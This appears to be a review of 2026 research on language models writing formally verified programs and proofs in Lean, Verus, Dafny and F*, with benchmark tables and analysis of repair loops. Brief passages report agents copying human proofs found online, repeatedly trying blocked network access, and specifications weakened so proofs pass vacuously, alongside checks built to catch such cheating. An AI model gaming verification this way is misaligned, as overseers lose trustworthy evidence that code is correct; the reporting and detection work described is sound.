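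The theorem is about the restated specification and the translated program, so a mistake in step 1 or 2 could make the proof worthless. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's tests, which include wrong answers that a good specification must reject. An agent reviewed each of 169 others and a sample of 40 from a further 178, and found none wrong or weakened. The researchers also ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. For 27 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the tools could handle it, for example by storing text as bytes. These checks make a widespread error unlikely, but the researchers ran only about a tenth of the translated programs.

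### What the proofs cost

Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, with three agents working in parallel. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20 at list prices. The slowest took 70 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and no proof needed more than seven of the 40 checks allowed. The proofs cost $1,792 in total, or about $1.78 per problem. The group of problems that the researchers scored as hardest took about three and a half times as long as the easiest group and cost three times as much.

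To see how much the choice of model mattered, Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of the theorems to nine models, with a limit of ten official checks each. They varied the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does:

| Theorems proved out of 10 | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Average cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $3.59–$7.97 |
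| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.20–$3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.94–$2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.44–$1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no proofs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $2.21–$2.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.39–$0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.00–$1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 | $0.17–$0.22 |

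Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, and the researchers skipped the other seven, which were on the hardest theorems. Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts with the same tools and limits. The sample has only ten theorems, few of them hard, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cheap models could also prove harder theorems. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest, at a median of $2.17 each, although the researchers had improved the instructions by then. They also reran the whole benchmark with GPT-6 Luna trying every theorem first and Opus 5.5 trying those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the other 179. The recorded cost fell to $643, or $0.48 per proof, though the costs of some sessions are missing. The median time rose to 32 minutes, partly because of abandoned attempts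 and technical interruptions.

The effort setting still mattered for the smallest models on the hardest proofs. At its two highest settings, Haiku 5.5 proved the ten most expensive theorems from that second run, but at low effort it gave up on each within about two minutes.

### Why the score rose from 14% to 100%

The two headline results differ in model, proof language and number of attempts. To help separate the effects of these differences, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems from the original Verus task with the longest reference proofs. Each of these proofs adds between 527 and 1,777 lines to the program.

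| | Original test | Verus rerun | Rust-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Proof language | Verus | Verus | Lean |
| Problems | 946 | 50 with the longest proofs | 1,007 |
| Attempts | one | up to 10, with error messages | up to 40 official checks, plus free use of Lean |
| Accepted at the first attempt or check | 13.95% | 36% (18 of 50) | 71% of theorems |
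| Proved in the end | 13.95% | 98% (49 of 50) | 100% |

The rerun suggests that the switch to Lean was not the main cause. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems in Verus, at a median cost of $0.92 per problem. Rust-Prover's problem set included 47 of the 50, and Opus 5.5 had proved all the theorems for those 47 in Lean.

Repeated attempts with feedback helped. In the rerun, Opus 5.5 solved 18 problems at the first attempt and another 31 after seeing the errors Verus reported. But older and smaller models gained much less from extra attempts. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues found that ten independent attempts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 10.0% to 21.5%. Qwen 3.6, a small open model, reached only 11.84% after 20 rounds of repair. Haiku 4.5 failed even with Rust-Prover's tools.

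The newer models therefore account for much of the rise, and the clearest evidence is the contrast between the two Haikus. The first-attempt scores in Verus also support this. Opus 5.5 scored 36% on the problems with the longest proofs, while GPT-5.5 had scored 14% overall and under 7% on the LeetCode problems rated hard. However, the Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 was released, so it may have benefited from seeing them in training. This is less of a concern for the Lean results, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. A model could still have remembered an invariant from the Verus version, but it would have had to build the Lean proof around it.

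The 71% for Lean and the 36% for Verus are not comparable, because a Rust-Prover agent could test its proof many times before the first official check. It also had the English description and worked examples, and it could consult other proofs that Lean had already accepted. Access to other proofs was not essential, since agents eventually proved all 1,325 theorems in the second run of the benchmark, which isolated each theorem from the other proofs.

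The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 with a repair loop or Opus 5.5 with a single attempt at every Verus problem. Without those runs, it is unclear how many of the 86 percentage points came from the model and how many from the feedback. Most likely the two work together, with newer models making much better use of the same error messages.

### Theorems from real Lean projects

VeriContest's programs are self-contained, whereas the 500 theorems in *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) come from 23 open-source Lean projects, including work on compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. The model must prove each theorem, which is difficult because the proof relies on definitions that exist only in that project. On average, each theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from the project's other files, compared with 3 in VERINA.

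Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the study in February 2026, proved 41.0% of the theorems when the researchers picked out the relevant definitions and lemmas for it, and 34.8% when it received as much of the whole project as would fit in the prompt. It had eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three rounds of repair per attempt. Success rates were lower for theorems that depended on longer chains of definitions.

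Most later results use a subset of 100 tasks that Xin and colleagues prepared to test Harmonic's prover Aristotle. This subset is easier because the prover can also see the lemmas that precede the theorem in its file. Gemini-3-Pro solved 65 of the 100 tasks with those lemmas and 41 without them. The subset also includes few tasks from the largest projects. Two of these projects supply 119 of the full set's 500 tasks but only 5 of the subset's 100, and Gemini-3-Pro had proved 10.9% of the two projects' theorems in the whole-project test.

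By October 2026 the subset had become too easy for the best models. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested several models in different agent harnesses. FORALL-LEAN-AGENT is a framework that can run on top of an ordinary coding agent. It adds tools for searching Lean code, restricts which files the agent can read, and has a fresh session of the model review each finished proof.

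| Model and effort | Harness | Solved out of 100 | Solved under strict axiom rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | Claude Code | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | Claude Code with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 100 | 96 | $111 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | Numina-Lean-Agent | 86 | not reported | $2,011 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | Claude Code | 96 | 89 | $157 |
| Claude Fable 5, low | Claude Code with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 100 | 89 | $350 |
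| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | OpenCode | 67 | 61 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | OpenCode with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 70 | 65 | $33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | Codex | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | Codex with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 100 | 88 | $62 |

Opus 5 solved every task with or without the framework. Its score falls to between 89 and 96 under the strict rules, which allow only Lean's three standard axioms. The drop occurs because twelve of the tasks can rely on project lemmas that break these rules, in some cases because a person left a `sorry` in the project. The audit found no proof in which an agent had introduced a forbidden axiom.

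Scores on this kind of test depend on the harness as well as the model. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 93 in OpenAI's Codex. Fable 5 did worse in Numina-Lean-Agent, a specialized Lean system, than in plain Claude Code, and cost almost 13 times as much. That comparison is not exact, because Numina made one long attempt per task while Claude Code could make up to eight short ones. Lwin also ran each configuration only once and did not hold every budget equal.

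Tests on public projects are also easy to spoil. Lwin found that in some runs, agents had found the original human proofs on the internet or in other copies on the disk and submitted nearly identical text. He then blocked these routes. During the Numina run, agents working on 26 of 86 audited tasks made 425 requests to public code-hosting sites, and the network filter blocked all of them. Login errors, by contrast, lowered scores by producing 229 false records of failure.

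Lwin did not run the full set of 500 tasks, so the perfect score is weak evidence about the largest projects. The score also depends on lemmas that people had already worked out. In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max on 100 VeriSoftBench tasks in November 2026, after removing the supporting theorems. The three models solved 56.3% on average, and 77.0% when given a replacement library that the VeriBase system built automatically. GLM 5.2 reached 81.0% with the automatic library and 84.0% with the human one, so models can now do much of this preparatory work too. Writing an entire project remains harder. In *Vero* (2026), the best agent completed 27 of 43 Lean projects that required both code and proofs.

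### Statements without a known proof

The older benchmarks in the previous section are now nearly saturated as tests of proof writing. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services harness that runs Claude Fable 5. An EasyProver agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of them.

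EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 statements in VERINA and all 77 in AlgoVeri. It settled 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, a set of proof obligations from industrial verification on which no model in an earlier evaluation had scored above 3%. On CLEVER, it settled 113 of the 143 tasks that worked with its version of Lean. These figures include disproofs of false statements, as does Harmonic's earlier score of 96.8% on VERINA, for which Aristotle proved 160 statements and disproved 23. EasyProver was given both the program and the theorem, so its AlgoVeri result is not comparable with the earlier scores for writing both program and proof.

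Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test called AEGIS. One agent wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what each program should do. The researchers sampled 2,000 statements, excluding any that were meant to be false or that random testing had already disproved. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 (52.7%) and settled none of the others. It proved 66.7% of the statements about easy problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones.

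This is far below Rust-Prover's 100%, even though both systems use Aeneas and many of the problems come from the same website. The time limit probably explains only part of the gap, since nine in ten of Rust-Prover's proofs took under nine minutes. The choice of statements may matter more. Every VeriContest problem already had a proof when it entered the benchmark, but there was no guarantee that the AEGIS statements could be proved, and some of the unsettled ones may be false. VeriContest's specifications also limit the size of the inputs, as the original problems do. Some AEGIS statements don't, so their proofs have to cover inputs that the program's author didn't have in mind.

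Even modest claims about short programs can be hard to prove in this form. One program sorts the numbers in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. EasyProver needed more than 300 lines of Lean to prove only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length. It could not prove even that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error. The translated version of the merge sort has eight loops, and the proof has to show that the positions they read and write always stay within bounds.

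## How much do models gain from the checker's error messages?

Claude Opus 5.5 solved most of the VeriContest problems with the longest proofs only after seeing Verus's error messages. The messages may have shown it what to fix, or it may have benefited from trying again. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare repair with an equal number of fresh attempts, and few have done so.

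### Inside a repair loop

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built a loop for Dafny that works as follows:

1. The model receives the task and writes a complete Dafny file.
2. A script confirms that the original preconditions and postconditions are still present, and searches for commands that skip checking, such as `assume`.
3. Dafny checks the file. If Dafny accepts it, a second language model looks for subtler cheating, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true. If this reviewer finds nothing, the loop ends.
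4. If any check fails, the model receives its last file, its reasoning and the error messages. It also receives running notes, which a language model updates after every attempt to preserve lessons from earlier rounds.
5. The model writes a new file, and the cycle repeats until a file passes or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model writes the `Largest` method from the first section but forgets the third invariant:

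```dafny
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m in s
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

Dafny 4 reports an error of this form, here without its line numbers:

```
Error: a postcondition could not be proved on this return path
Related location: this is the postcondition that could not be proved
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
```

The message identifies the claim Dafny could not prove but does not mention the loop or a missing invariant. The model has to work out whether the code is wrong or the proof lacks a fact. Here the code is right. After the loop, Dafny can prove that `m` is in the sequence but nothing about how `m` compares with the other elements.

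A tempting first revision is to copy the postcondition into the loop as an invariant. Dafny then reports that the new invariant could not be proved on entry, because `m` is only the first element at that point and later ones may be larger. This second message is more useful, since it shows that the claim is too strong at the start. The model can weaken it to cover only the elements the loop has already visited, by replacing `|s|` with `i`:

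```dafny
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
```

Dafny accepts this version. Finding the invariant is harder than understanding the error. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a Dafny system with separate routines for different repair tasks. The routine that diagnoses errors succeeded 88.2% of the time, while the one that writes invariants had the lowest success rate, 64.7%.

Repair loops use the checker's messages in different ways. In the AlgoVeri tests, Zhao and colleagues simply told the model that its attempt was incorrect and included the checker's errors. *VeruSteer* (2026) describes a loop for Verus that chooses one type of error per round and passes the first error of that type to a specialized repair agent. If the agent produces no acceptable revision, the loop keeps the old program.

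The wording of a message can matter as well. *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) reports that richer type errors can help coding agents correct their code. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), an agent playing a text game did much better when the error listed the commands it could use instead. An error that gave only the location of the mistake did not help enough. A verifier usually cannot offer such a list, because there are infinitely many possible invariants.

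### The gains in Dafny

In June 2026, Breen and colleagues tested their loop on two benchmarks. In DafnyBench, the model restores missing hints. In LCB-Pro-Dafny, their own set of 250 programming contest problems, the model receives a description and a formal specification and writes the whole program with its proof.

| June 2026 | Model | One attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (782 programs) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.5% | 92.7% |
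| DafnyBench | GPT-5.5, medium effort | 54.6% | 88.9% |
| DafnyBench | GPT-5.5, low effort | 54.1% | 85.3% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, easy (100 problems) | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 75.0% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium (100) | GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, hard (50) | GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, all | GPT-5.5 | 11.6% | 56.4% |

Breen and colleagues give the budget as 20 attempts, but the DafnyBench figures match their results after 15 attempts. They describe 92.7% as 6.5 points above the best earlier result, but Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 89.2% with ten attempts in September 2025, so the improvement was about 3.5 points.

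GPT-5.5 scores about the same on its first attempt as the best models of 2024 did. With revisions, those models levelled off near 65%, while GPT-5.5 rose to almost 89%. The prompts and tools differed, but the comparison suggests that some of the progress since 2024 appears only when a model can revise its work.

On DafnyBench, most of the gain came in the first five rounds, while on the contest problems the success rate kept rising steadily with more rounds. This is probably because a DafnyBench program is already correct and needs only hints. On the contest problems, the model writes the whole program and may have to change its algorithm as well as its proof.

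The loop counts any program Dafny accepts as a success, and these specifications did not limit running time. Breen and colleagues translated the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contest's original tests. None returned a wrong answer, but 38 passed and the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit, partly because the translated code is slow.

### Comparing repair with fresh attempts

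Comparing one attempt with a 15-round loop cannot show that the error messages helped, because the loop also gives the model 14 more chances. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time it starts afresh. The chance that at least one of 15 fresh attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. A loop that reached 90% in 15 rounds would therefore be worse than ignoring the errors and starting again each time, even though 90% is far higher than the 20% for a single attempt.

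An equal-compute comparison gives both methods the same budget. With 150 generations, for example, a researcher can compare 150 fresh attempts with ten 15-round chains with feedback, counting a problem as solved if the checker accepts any result. If the chains solve more problems, the feedback helped.

Zhao and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts at equal compute, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Repair did not clearly beat fresh attempts in Dafny, Verus or Lean, and 15-round chains often did worse. The model stopped improving after about three rounds, once it had fixed the simple errors. Gemini-3 Flash, by contrast, nearly tripled its Dafny pass rate over 15 rounds and kept improving in Verus too. But Zhao and colleagues did not run the equal-compute comparison on Gemini, so some of its improvement may come from having more attempts.

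The number of chains can change which model looks best. GPT-OSS-120B solved 11 of AlgoVeri's 77 Lean problems after the semantic filter, but it had ten chains. GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine and Gemini-3 Flash solved six with only one chain each.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the parts of a repair prompt. They tested two small open models in Lean: Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model with its reasoning mode turned off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in proofs. The problems were hard ones from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. For each problem, the researchers took one failed proof and gave the model four new attempts with each type of prompt:

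| What the prompt adds to the problem | Qwen, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

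Qwen used the content of the error messages, since the message from its own failed proof helped it more than a similar one from another problem. Most of this benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version, so the messages mainly helped Qwen update its syntax. Even with the right message, the benefit only offset the harm of seeing the failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the error messages.

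One possible cause of the harm is that models copy their failed attempts. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 60.8% of attempts when the prompt showed it, but in only 1.6% when the prompt showed another theorem's proof. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports similar copying by small models writing ordinary Python, which returned a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries. Fresh attempts did at least as well as repair and used far fewer tokens.

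Li and Li also ran chains of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. DeepSeek-Prover's repair chains succeeded 24.5% of the time, against 75.3% for fresh attempts. Qwen's rates were 44.5% and 62.8%, but with so few problems that gap could be due to chance. Comparing equal numbers of attempts favours repair, because its prompts are longer, averaging about 9,100 tokens for Qwen against 115 for fresh prompts. With the same total number of tokens, repair fell further behind.

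Results with stronger models suggest the opposite. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean. Revising a proof with error messages beat the same number of fresh attempts, was more cost-effective, and contributed more than any other part of their agent. Even 20 fresh attempts solved only about 5% of the problems with each of the four models tested. Keeping notes on earlier failures brought the second-largest gain, and the stronger models benefited more from the whole system.

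These findings are compatible if the ability to use error messages grows with a model's general ability. Small models tend to repeat their mistakes, while stronger ones can try a different approach. Breen and colleagues based their loop on the agent from Requena and colleagues, but did not compare it with 15 or 20 fresh attempts. On VeriContest, ten fresh attempts only about doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate. GPT-5.5's rate on the contest problems rose almost fivefold, which would be a large gain from extra attempts alone, but the models and tasks differ too much to tell whether the error messages made the difference.

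A repair loop can also look effective because the first prompt left out useful information. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested two versions of a tool that writes ordinary code. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and by 871% when the model saw the test results only as feedback. After that, the two versions followed similar paths. Across all their tools, low-cost models made most of their gains in the first three or four repairs.

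### Planning the program and proof together

Error messages help less when the program itself is hard to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two Lean functions that return the largest element of a list.

The first is recursive and returns the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. The proof follows the same steps, because if the result is right for the rest of the list, it is right for the whole list.

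The second function goes through the list with `foldl`, a library function, and keeps a running maximum. Its proof needs the generalization to any starting maximum described in the first section, but nothing in the specification suggests this. A model that writes this function first may not discover that it needs the generalization until a proof attempt fails.

P³, presented in August 2026, makes an agent plan the code and the proof before writing either. The agent sketches several programs, each with the invariants and lemmas its proof would need, and chooses the one that looks easiest to prove while still following the instructions. It then writes the code and the proof, fixing small errors as it goes, but returns to planning if the proof needs an invariant or a major lemma missing from the plan.

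Li and colleagues compared P³ with a plain Lean agent and with an agent that wrote the program first and then the proof. All three received Lean's error messages and had up to $30 and three hours per task. A solution also had to follow an instruction about the algorithm or its speed. The table gives the better of the two other agents' scores, followed by the score for P³:

| August 2026, all in Lean | VERINA (189 tasks) | AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | Lean4Commit0 (108 tasks) |
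|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72.0% → 77.2% | 36.4% → 44.2% | 13.0% → 18.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 60.8% → 72.0% | 33.8% → 39.0% | 11.1% → 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0% → 73.0% | 35.1% → 40.3% | 13.0% → 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% → 74.6% | 40.3% → 48.1% | 17.6% → 22.2% |

Lean4Commit0 is the researchers' own benchmark. Each task models the main functions of a real software library, often with requirements that link several functions. In a configuration library, for instance, looking up a setting must return the value the program last stored.

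P³ came first in all twelve comparisons. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a difference of a few tasks could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all twelve results. To check whether the proof sketch mattered, they also had Opus 4.7 plan only the program, without sketching the proof. This version scored 69.8% on VERINA, 44.8% on AlgoVeri and 13.9% on Lean4Commit0, all below P³. On Lean4Commit0 it also did worse than writing the program first without such a plan, perhaps because functions that look sensible separately can be hard to connect in one proof.

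Planning also reduced wasted repairs. With Opus 4.7 on AlgoVeri, the program-first agent rewrote both program and proof from scratch in 33.6% of runs, compared with 9.1% for P³. When the task was to delete an element from a balanced search tree, the program-first agent wrote 6,344 lines for a version that rearranged the tree in place and did not finish the proof. P³ compared this approach with rebuilding the tree, chose to rebuild, and finished in 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes.

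### Trying several versions of a program

A system can write several versions of a program and try to prove them all, instead of predicting which will be easiest to prove. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) did this in Why3 with 73 programming exercises. For each exercise, GPT-5.4 wrote four programs, one recursive and one with loops for arrays, and the same two for lists. After every program had passed 20 tests, GPT-5.5 added the proof annotations and had two chances to repair them.

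Of the 292 programs, 96 passed verification on the first attempt, 131 after one repair and 154 after two. Recursive programs passed more often than those with loops (84 of 146 against 70 of 146), probably because their proofs can follow the structure of the specification. Repair narrowed the gap by adding missing loop invariants. Of the 138 programs that still failed, 62 had only one claim left to prove.

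At least one version passed for 49 of the 73 exercises, compared with 44 for the best single type, recursive programs on arrays. The extra five exercises required four times as many programs, and Yu and Martins did not test whether four attempts at the best type would have done as well. Their results show that a program's form affects how easily a model can verify it, but not that varying the form is the best use of the extra attempts.

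### When to use pass@1 and when to use a loop score

A repair-loop score measures how often the model, checker and harness together produce an accepted program within a given budget. Unlike pass@1, it also depends on how well the model interprets errors and whether it abandons an approach that is not working.

Models can rank differently on first-attempt success than on success after several attempts. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one only on correct solutions and the other also on explanations of errors. The version trained on explanations did slightly worse at the first attempt but better after five.

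For code that must pass a checker before it runs, the loop score is usually the better measure of reliability, because a rejected attempt wastes time and money but the program never runs. The score means little without its budget, such as eight rounds for GPT-5.3 Codex on AlgoVeri or 40 official checks per theorem for Rust-Prover. To show that feedback caused a gain, a study also needs the score for fresh attempts with the same budget.

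Pass@1 is the better measure when someone will use a model's first answer without a reliable check. In verified programming, this mainly applies to specifications, because a checker's errors cannot reveal a forgotten requirement, as the 2026 VeriBench results showed.

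## Can models write F*?

F* is both a proof assistant like Lean and a solver-based verifier like Dafny and Verus. In studies from 2024 and 2025, the best models solved between 33% and 58% of problems taken from real F* projects. In 2026, agents have written F* programs of more than 100,000 lines, though almost everything known about this work comes from F*'s own developers.

### A type that is also a specification

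In F*, the specification is part of a function's type. Here is a type for the largest-element function from the first section, followed by an implementation:

```fstar
val largest (l: list int {Cons? l})
  : Tot (m: int {mem m l /\ (forall x. mem x l ==> x <= m)})

let rec largest l =
  match l with
  | [x] -> x
  | x :: rest ->
    let m = largest rest in
    if x > m then x else m
```

This type means that `largest` takes a non-empty list `l` of integers, always finishes, has no side effects, and returns an integer `m` that is in `l` and at least as large as every `x` in `l`. The conditions in braces serve the same purpose as the `requires` and `ensures` lines in Dafny.

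F* works out which logical claims must hold for the code to have this type and sends them to Z3, the solver that Dafny and Verus also use. As with the recursive Lean version in the previous section, the proof follows the recursion. F* uses the function's own type as the induction hypothesis, so the author needs no loop invariant. If Z3 fails on a harder function, the author adds lemmas, which are functions whose type is the statement and whose body is the proof.

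`Tot` is an effect annotation meaning that the function is total (it finishes on every input) and pure (it only computes a result). Code annotated `Dv` may run forever, `ST` code may read and change memory, and `ML` code may do anything an ordinary program can. `GTot` marks ghost code, which exists only for the proof. F* rejects a `Tot` function that calls code with a more permissive effect. If a model added a line to `largest` that printed each element, F* would reject the function even though it still returned the right answer.

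Pulse is an extension of F* for programs that change memory or run several threads. A Pulse function's precondition lists the memory the function will use. The function cannot access any other memory, so its proof does not have to account for the rest.

### Small models trained on F* code

The largest study of models and F*, *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), predates coding agents. It collected about 600,000 lines of F* from eight open-source projects, including code that runs in Windows, Linux, Python and Firefox. Removing duplicates and proofs that Z3 could finish unaided left 32,054 definitions. A second version of the dataset has 54,404 definitions and about 940,000 lines.

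For each problem, the model received a type and had to write a definition that F* would accept. Depending on the type, this meant writing a program, a proof or both. The prompt also contained earlier code from the same file, similar definitions from elsewhere, and the names of lemmas that might help. The researchers trained three small models on part of the dataset and compared them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received only the prompt. Each model had ten attempts and saw no error messages:

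| Solved within ten attempts | Same projects as the training data | Two other projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 18.5% |
| StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters), untrained on this dataset | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| StarCoder, trained | 44.0% | 32.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion), untrained on this dataset | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Phi-2, trained | 31.1% | 21.0% |

Training made the tiny Phi-2 about as good as GPT-3.5 and StarCoder better than GPT-4. However, the study limited every model to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the surrounding code. On a random sample of 100 problems, GPT-4 solved 50 when allowed up to 16,000 tokens, while the trained StarCoder solved 45 with the 2,048-token limit. GPT-4's training data may also have included the answers, since all the projects were on GitHub.

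A trained Phi-2 solved 31.1% of the problems from familiar projects when given the earlier definitions from the file, but only 21.9% without them. On the second version of the dataset, with a better method for finding similar definitions, StarCoder reached 56.1% on familiar projects and 58.1% on others. Part of that rise may be because the second version had a larger share of problems with simple types, which are easier.

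A simple type guarantees little. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a function that always returns 42 satisfies a type that requires only a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Models did best on such types and worst on lemmas, whose types specify exactly what must be proved.

Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, tried to make up for the shortage of F* code, which accounts for less than 0.002% of Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. They had language models invent F* problems and answers, then used F* to check the answers. Correct answers became training examples, and failed ones, paired with their error messages, became repair exercises. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, PoPilot, on this material along with existing F* definitions and some exercises in other languages.

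The test had 1,000 definitions from real projects. Each model made five attempts, then five repairs of one failed attempt:

| | Five attempts and five repairs | Ten fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PoPilot | 39.4% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the model PoPilot started from | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 23.8% |

The "64%" in the title compares PoPilot with GPT-4o, which was not the strongest competing model. With ten fresh attempts each, PoPilot solved about a third more problems than DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Training on existing F* definitions alone raised Qwen's score from 24.4% to 31.7%, and the other material added another 7.7 points, so the synthetic data accounts for only about half of the gain.

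Repair exercises helped when they included errors that models had made, but not when they used only errors the researchers created by mechanically altering correct code. Even so, repair raised PoPilot's score by less than one point more than fresh attempts did.

General models could already write some basic F*. On short, self-contained exercises, GPT-4o's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. Real projects were harder because each definition depends on many others.

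### Writing a format description instead of a proof

A model can also produce verified code without writing any F*. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe et al., 2024) used GPT-4 agents to write descriptions of network packet formats in a small language called 3D. EverParse, a tool built on F*, turns these descriptions into C code that is guaranteed to handle memory safely and to accept exactly the packets the description allows.

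In the description of a TCP option, for example, the first byte must be 0, 1 or 2, and its value determines which fields follow. The agents wrote such rules from the official internet standards and revised them after syntax errors or failed tests. The tests used real packets and up to 200 generated ones for each format. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, classified each packet as valid or invalid.

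For 9 of 20 formats, the agents produced a description that passed every test. For the other 11, the researchers found that Wireshark was accepting packets that broke the standard. After two of the researchers corrected the test labels by hand, the agents had a passing description for all 20. The result for all 20 therefore depends on human judgement about what each standard requires.

A description could pass the tests and still be wrong. One description of ARP, a protocol for finding devices on a local network, allowed extra data at the end of a packet, and no test caught the mistake. The researchers found it by using Z3 to search for a packet that one candidate description would accept and another would reject. If neither description accepts a packet that the other rejects, the two are equivalent. The same method exposed errors in three descriptions that F* experts had written by hand.

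3D suited GPT-4 because it is a small language, with a manual of about 2,000 lines, though the agents still made frequent syntax errors. The approach works only where a verified generator already exists, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could write the F* proofs itself.

### What agents wrote in 2026

In late spring 2025, F* co-creator Nikhil Swamy and a colleague considered using models to verify the algorithms in a standard textbook, *Introduction to Algorithms*. They had been training models on more than a million lines of F* and Pulse, but found them inadequate and set the project aside. In March 2026, Swamy reported in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had done much of the project in about a month. The agents wrote more than 100,000 lines covering about 50 algorithms and data structures, and Swamy wrote no specifications,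 code or proofs himself.

The agents ran F* repeatedly and revised their work after each error. The first 10,000 lines came quickly, but many of the specifications were poor. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path from one point in a network to every other, shows how they improved:

- The first version guaranteed only that the distance from the starting point to itself was at most zero.
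- A later one added a pointless loop that checked the distances after the algorithm had finished. Agents assigned to review the specifications missed this, and Swamy found it himself.
- Another guaranteed that no reported distance was longer than the true one. A program that reported zero everywhere would have passed.
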